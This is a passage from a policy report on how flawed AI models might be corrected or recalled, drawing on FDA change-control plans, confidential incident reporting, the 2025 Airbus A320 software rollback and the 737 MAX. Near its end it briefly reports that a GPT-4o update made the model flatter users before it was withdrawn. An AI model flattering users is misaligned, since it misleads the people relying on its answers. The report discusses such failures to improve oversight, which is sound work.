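Medical software, like a vendor's model, changes after hospitals start using it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. This review protects patients from untested changes but delays fixes.

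Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can approve some future changes along with the device, in what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how the maker will inform users;
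- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

For example, the maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to catch at least 95% of bleeds in a separate set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. The maker can release the new version without submitting another application if it passes, but otherwise has to keep the old one. The plan would not cover using the program to look for tumours, because the program has to stay within its intended use.

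With such a plan, a hospital knows which changes to expect, and the maker can't choose an easier test after seeing the results. But the plan doesn't give the hospital the power to refuse an update or keep the old version. An update can also perform well on average but poorly at one site, as with the updated Epic sepsis model, whose suitable alert threshold varied widely between hospitals, so the hospital should still test each update on its own patients.

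The insurer could similarly ask in its contract that the vendor list the tests each kind of change must pass, in addition to giving notice of changes. A vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to promise to pass every customer's test, but it could more easily promise to publish its own tests and results before each change. The insurer could then decide which parts of its fixed test set to rerun first.

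### Reporting without naming the hospital

Some hospital software is not a regulated device. A chatbot that answers questions about bills would need no FDA review, and neither did the Epic sepsis model. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI covers both administrative and clinical tools. It recommends that hospitals report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially to an independent organisation, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons with other hospitals. Reportable events include near misses, unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update.

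Hospitals can report safety problems through existing channels, such as Patient Safety Organizations, which are federally listed bodies that collect and analyse confidential safety reports. A 2005 US law protects qualifying reports and analysis from most use in lawsuits, but leaves the original medical records available to patients and courts. This resembles the narrow safe harbour that would protect the insurer's analysis of the leak fault but not its conversation logs. The coalition was also planning a registry for health AI. If the tool is a regulated device, the hospital's legal reporting duties still apply.

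According to the guidance, voluntary reporting avoids a regulatory burden that could hold back useful AI. But it also lets a busy hospital skip reporting without consequences. Removing the hospital's identity also loses information, because blinded reporting can deliberately remove the location, and Babic and colleagues count a missing location as a serious defect. A sensible compromise would be to remove the name but keep the type of hospital, a broad description of its patients, the software version and the number of times staff used the tool that month. Even those details might identify a hospital in a small region, so the independent organisation may have to publish less than it receives.

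### What general AI models could borrow

Medicine's practice of giving duties to users as well as makers would be the easiest to apply to AI. A hospital only has to report the worst events within ten working days, and the company that can investigate them does so. An insurer could do the same, but the EU AI Act's similar duty won't apply to its AI assistant. Financial loss from a burst pipe would also need its own reporting threshold, because the medical rules cover only death and injury.

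A common set of codes could start with a short list, such as "left out a condition", "used an outdated document" and "acted without consent". It should include a code for gradual deterioration, which the medical system lacks. Somebody should also review the reports marked "other" to find missing codes.

Correcting a product in place suits hosted models even better than scanners, because a vendor can repair its model for all customers in one evening without anyone installing anything. However, the customers may not know about the repair. A device maker has to send its customers a letter explaining what was wrong. The vendor of a hosted model should send one too, even when the repair requires no action from customers. The letter would let the insurer look for its own customers who received bad answers before the repair.

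Other parts of the medical system depend on a product having a defined purpose, which general models lack. US rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended, and the maker states the intended use on the label. A general model may answer insurance questions, write poems and correct computer code. Leaving out a policy exclusion is a dangerous fault in the insurer's assistant but might be acceptable in a one-line summary for a student. Because the insurer's assistant has a defined purpose, a medical-style rule would fit it better than the model inside it.

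A medical device is also registered, so a report can identify it by its product code, its authorisation number and a unique identifier for the version or model. The tests of dated model names showed that one name can cover several configurations of a hosted model. Until vendors publish an identifier that changes whenever the model's behaviour could change, two insurers that report the same fault under one name may have been using different configurations.

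To send a recall notice directly, a maker has to know who uses its product. A scanner manufacturer knows which hospitals bought its machines. The vendor of a hosted AI model knows who pays for the model, but when an application vendor builds a product on it, the model vendor may not know which insurers and town councils use that product, and has to rely on the application vendor to warn them. If a model's weights can be downloaded, its maker may have no list of users at all, so an organisation that runs the model should subscribe to the maker's security notices and check its release page regularly.

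## How aviation corrects aircraft that airlines may not redesign

An airline may replace a faulty flight-control computer, but it may not rewrite the software inside. Like the hospital and the insurer, it depends on the maker for a lasting repair. The main difference from medicine is that an aviation authority can bar every operator of an aircraft type from flying it until a known fault is corrected, whereas a medical recall goes through the maker.

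### Who does what

The airline operates and maintains its aircraft and reports defects. The maker receives reports from all its customers, investigates them and designs a correction. The regulator then makes the correction binding through an airworthiness directive, a legal order to fix an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part.

An airworthiness directive states which aircraft it covers, what is unsafe, what the operator must do and by when. An operator with a different solution can ask the regulator to approve it as an alternative. The regulator responsible for the manufacturer usually acts first and others follow. For Airbus, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues the directive and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopts it for US-registered aircraft.

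The airline must also confirm the work. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Subpart V—Records and Reports*, an aircraft may not fly after maintenance until an authorised mechanic or repairer has signed that it is in condition for safe operation.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US airline | Listed failures, such as a fire in flight, and any other defect that it thinks may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of a daily reporting period that runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m. |
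| US airline | A summary of other mechanical interruptions and diversions, and of engines removed early | The 10th of the following month |
| US maker | Listed failures, malfunctions and defects in its products | 24 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| Individual in the EU, such as a pilot | Listed safety occurrences | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU airline | The same occurrences | 72 hours after becoming aware |
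| EU maker | The same, where its product may be at fault | 72 hours after identifying the unsafe condition |

An airline's report to the FAA must identify the aircraft, the part, the apparent cause and the action taken. The airline may not withhold the report because some of this information is missing, and must send a supplement when it learns more. The insurer's report on the leak fault would contain much the same information.

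A maker's reporting deadline starts only when the maker concludes that its product is unsafe, so a maker that takes four months to decide this can still report on time. European rules limit this delay by also setting deadlines for the analysis. According to EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, an organisation that identifies a safety risk must give the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results within three months. The American 24-hour rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), exempts foreign makers whose products the FAA has approved, so Airbus answers mainly to EASA.

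European authorities also share the reports they receive. Each has 30 days to copy a report into a central database that all the others can search, so they can connect similar failures in, for example, Portugal and Finland.

### Confidential reports of near misses

Defect reports cover broken equipment, but they are a poor way to learn that a tired pilot misread a display and corrected the mistake in time, because the pilot may fear punishment for admitting it. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for such cases. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has no power to punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it roughly 100,000 reports a year.

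NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the identification strip to the reporter as proof of the submission date, and put selected reports in a public database. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish the reporter, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the fine or licence suspension when:

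- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record the violation, and the waiver doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the reporter or a passenger from suing. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can't ask the reporter further questions. The reports are voluntary, so, like medical device reports, they can't show how often something happens.

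European law also protects people who report incidents from punishment by their employers. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* describes two exceptions, for wilful misconduct and for serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law can also override the protection against prosecution. For AI, the employer rule would be more useful to copy than a waiver of licence penalties, because the insurer's engineers aren't licensed, but one who loaded last year's policy wording by mistake may well fear for their job. Neither scheme would protect the insurer from its customers' claims, which is the harder problem for the AI near-miss proposals discussed earlier.

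### The Airbus A320 reversal, October to December 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reposted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa.

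JetBlue's mechanics used flight recorder data to trace the fault to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. They replaced it, tested the system and found no further faults. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue declared the system fit for continued service. The repair was complete as far as one airline could tell, but if the weakness lay in the software, a new computer with the same software would have it too, and so would thousands of other aircraft.

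Investigators needed the manufacturers' help to find the cause. They sent the computers to Thales, which built them, and Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an account from Belgium's solar research centre, reports that the tests left only one candidate. A high-energy particle had probably struck the electronics and flipped a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Aircraft computers normally survive this, for example because several channels make the same calculation and outvote a corrupted one. Airbus concluded that a recent software version, L104, had left the computer vulnerable. AeroMorning reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

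On Friday 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus sent an alert to airlines. According to The Air Current, which reviewed the alert, it told airlines to return to an earlier software version or install a computer that already had it, which would take about three hours. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevator sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but they could fly the aircraft for up to three flight cycles without passengers to reach a workshop.

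Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and announced on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work. The Indian airline IndiGo had finished nearly all of its 200 or so affected aircraft by the morning of 29 November without cancelling a flight, according to ch-aviation (2025). The Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets until 8 December because it expected serious disruption.

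The figure of 6,000 probably includes many aircraft that needed no work. American Airlines first counted about 340 aircraft, then 209 after Airbus clarified which configurations were affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that it covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need a change. It puts labour at $255 per aircraft, excluding parts and cancelled flights.

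#### Acting before the cause was certain

The regulators acted before the fault was fully explained, and part of the first explanation was doubtful. Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation", but SIDC points out that no solar proton event was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Airbus has not publicly explained what in L104 caused the weakness. Daniels (2026), an engineer who has written flight software for Airbus aircraft, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, but he calls this a guess. The US investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

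Going back to the earlier version made sense under either explanation, since that version had flown without the new weakness. Similarly, the insurer had a workable repair for the leak fault before it could explain the fault.

Three passengers allege in a lawsuit that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault across its fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. No court had ruled on the allegation, but if it is true, earlier reports might have exposed the weakness before anyone was hurt.

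#### What made the reversal quick

The airlines could act within days because four things were already in place.

**Each software version has its own part numbers.** EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) lists the affected computers as 3945129118 and 3945128224. Computers with the earlier software, L103+, are numbered 3945129117 and 3945128223. Only the last digit differs in each pair, but a mechanic can check it in the maintenance records or on the computer.

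**A register of aircraft.** Every airliner has a registration and a known operator, and US airlines must send the FAA an up-to-date list of the aircraft they fly on scheduled services. The FAA could therefore send its emergency directive directly to all known US owners and operators, and the directive bound them as soon as they received it.

The earlier software version, L103+, was approved and had already been in service, so Airbus did not have to write and certify new software over a weekend.

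EU law forbids anyone to operate an aircraft without following the directives that apply to it, so airlines could not wait until after the holiday weekend to comply. The directive also banned reinstalling the affected version, which guards against an old spare reintroducing the fault months later.

EASA replaced its emergency directive with AD 2026-0134 on 8 July 2026, after a public consultation in April. The new directive keeps the original requirements, defines the affected computers more clearly and requires airlines to update the flight manual. It also lets them install later versions that Airbus has approved. The emergency directive had allowed only L103+, so without a revision airlines could not have installed a repaired version.

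### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same regulatory system failed badly a few years earlier. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive based on Boeing's advice. The directive required airlines to add a pilot procedure to the flight manual, but it did not name MCAS or require a software change.

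In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

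A binding directive therefore depends on an accurate account of the fault. The A320 regulators also relied heavily on the maker's analysis, but Airbus itself asked for drastic action. The remedies differed too. MCAS had been part of the MAX from the start, so there was no earlier software to restore, and the FAA did not let the aircraft carry passengers again until November 2020. Regulators may act on a suspicion more readily when the repair takes three hours than when they have to ground a fleet for 20 months.

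AI authorities would also depend on the vendor, probably more than aviation authorities depend on the manufacturer. A vendor may be the only party able to study a hosted model's weights, and it loses revenue if it concludes that the model is unsafe. Deployers' replay results offer a partial check, because a vendor will find it hard to blame a fault on insurers' prompts if ten insurers can each reproduce it.

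### Applying this to AI models

A vendor could roll back a hosted model faster than any airline can service an aircraft, because it can redirect every customer's requests to an earlier version in minutes. In practice, OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Hosted AI still largely lacks the other parts of aviation's system for correcting aircraft.

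| What the A320 reversal relied on | Equivalent for a hosted model |
|---|---|
| A part number for each version | A dated model name, which may cover many configurations |
| A register of aircraft and their operators | The vendor's list of paying accounts, which may not show who uses an application built on the model |
| An approved earlier version | An earlier version, if the vendor still serves it |
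| A public directive that binds operators | None that routinely names affected model versions |
| A signed check before each aircraft returns to service | Whatever tests the deployer chooses to run |

The last row shows a drawback of speed. A vendor can roll back a model without the insurer noticing, whereas an airline knows when its aircraft changes because its own mechanics do the work.

Differences between configurations are the larger obstacle. A320s vary, and American Airlines' first count shows that even specialists can misjudge which ones a fault affects. But Airbus could list the affected configurations in a document, whereas a general model has a different configuration for each combination of system prompt, document store and tools. Returning every customer to the old version would have fixed the insurer's leak fault, which also depended on the insurer's short-answer instruction.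 But it would have brought back the old version's faults for a hospital or town council that had no problem with the new one.

A notice modelled on an airworthiness directive could still handle the leak fault if it described the conditions as well as the version. It would need to give:

- a reliable identifier for the affected model version;
- the conditions for the fault, here an instruction to shorten answers in an assistant that explains contracts;
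- a test that shows whether a deployer is affected, such as a dozen questions about gradual damage;
- the accepted corrections, either removing the instruction or returning to the previous version;
- a deadline, and what to do in the meantime.

The test matters most because, although a mechanic can look up a part number, the insurer can't tell from a version name whether its own combination of prompt and documents triggers the fault.

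Downloaded weights resemble aircraft more closely in that a file's hash identifies it as a part number would, and each deployer has to install the correction itself. But without a register of users, an authority could publish a directive but not send it to the people who had to follow it.

### Powers to order AI systems corrected or withdrawn

Authorities have powers to act against AI systems, although none works like an airworthiness directive. The EU AI Act contains the broadest set. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must order the responsible company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, which can be no longer than 15 working days. If the company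 does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. Under the Act, a recall can mean disabling a system that deployers already use, which suits hosted software.

| Power | What an authority can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | Correction, withdrawal or recall of an AI system | The system must breach the Act |
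| AI Act, Article 82 | Removal of a risk from a system that complies with the Act | High-risk systems only |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model, by the European Commission | Directed at the model's provider |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 58 | A temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data | Must concern personal data |

These powers would barely apply to the insurer's assistant, for much the same reasons that the Act's reporting rules barely apply. A system that is not high-risk has few requirements under the Act to breach, even if its advice endangers someone's health. Authorities also have little to enforce under Article 79 against high-risk systems until the postponed requirements for those systems apply.

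Even where Article 79 applies, 15 working days is a long time for a hosted service. The insurer's assistant would handle about 70,000 conversations in those three weeks. An authority can set a shorter deadline, and should do so when the vendor can reverse the fault in minutes.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls.

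The United States has no general equivalent of Article 79. Regulators can act within their own fields, as the FDA does with AI medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission can seek restrictions on companies that harm consumers, and in 2023 it obtained a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance. The government can also use laws written for other purposes, as it did in June 2026, when an export-control order led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. The order gave Anthropic's customers no fault to test for and no correction to make, whereas an airline that receives a directive learns which part is unsafe and how to fix it.
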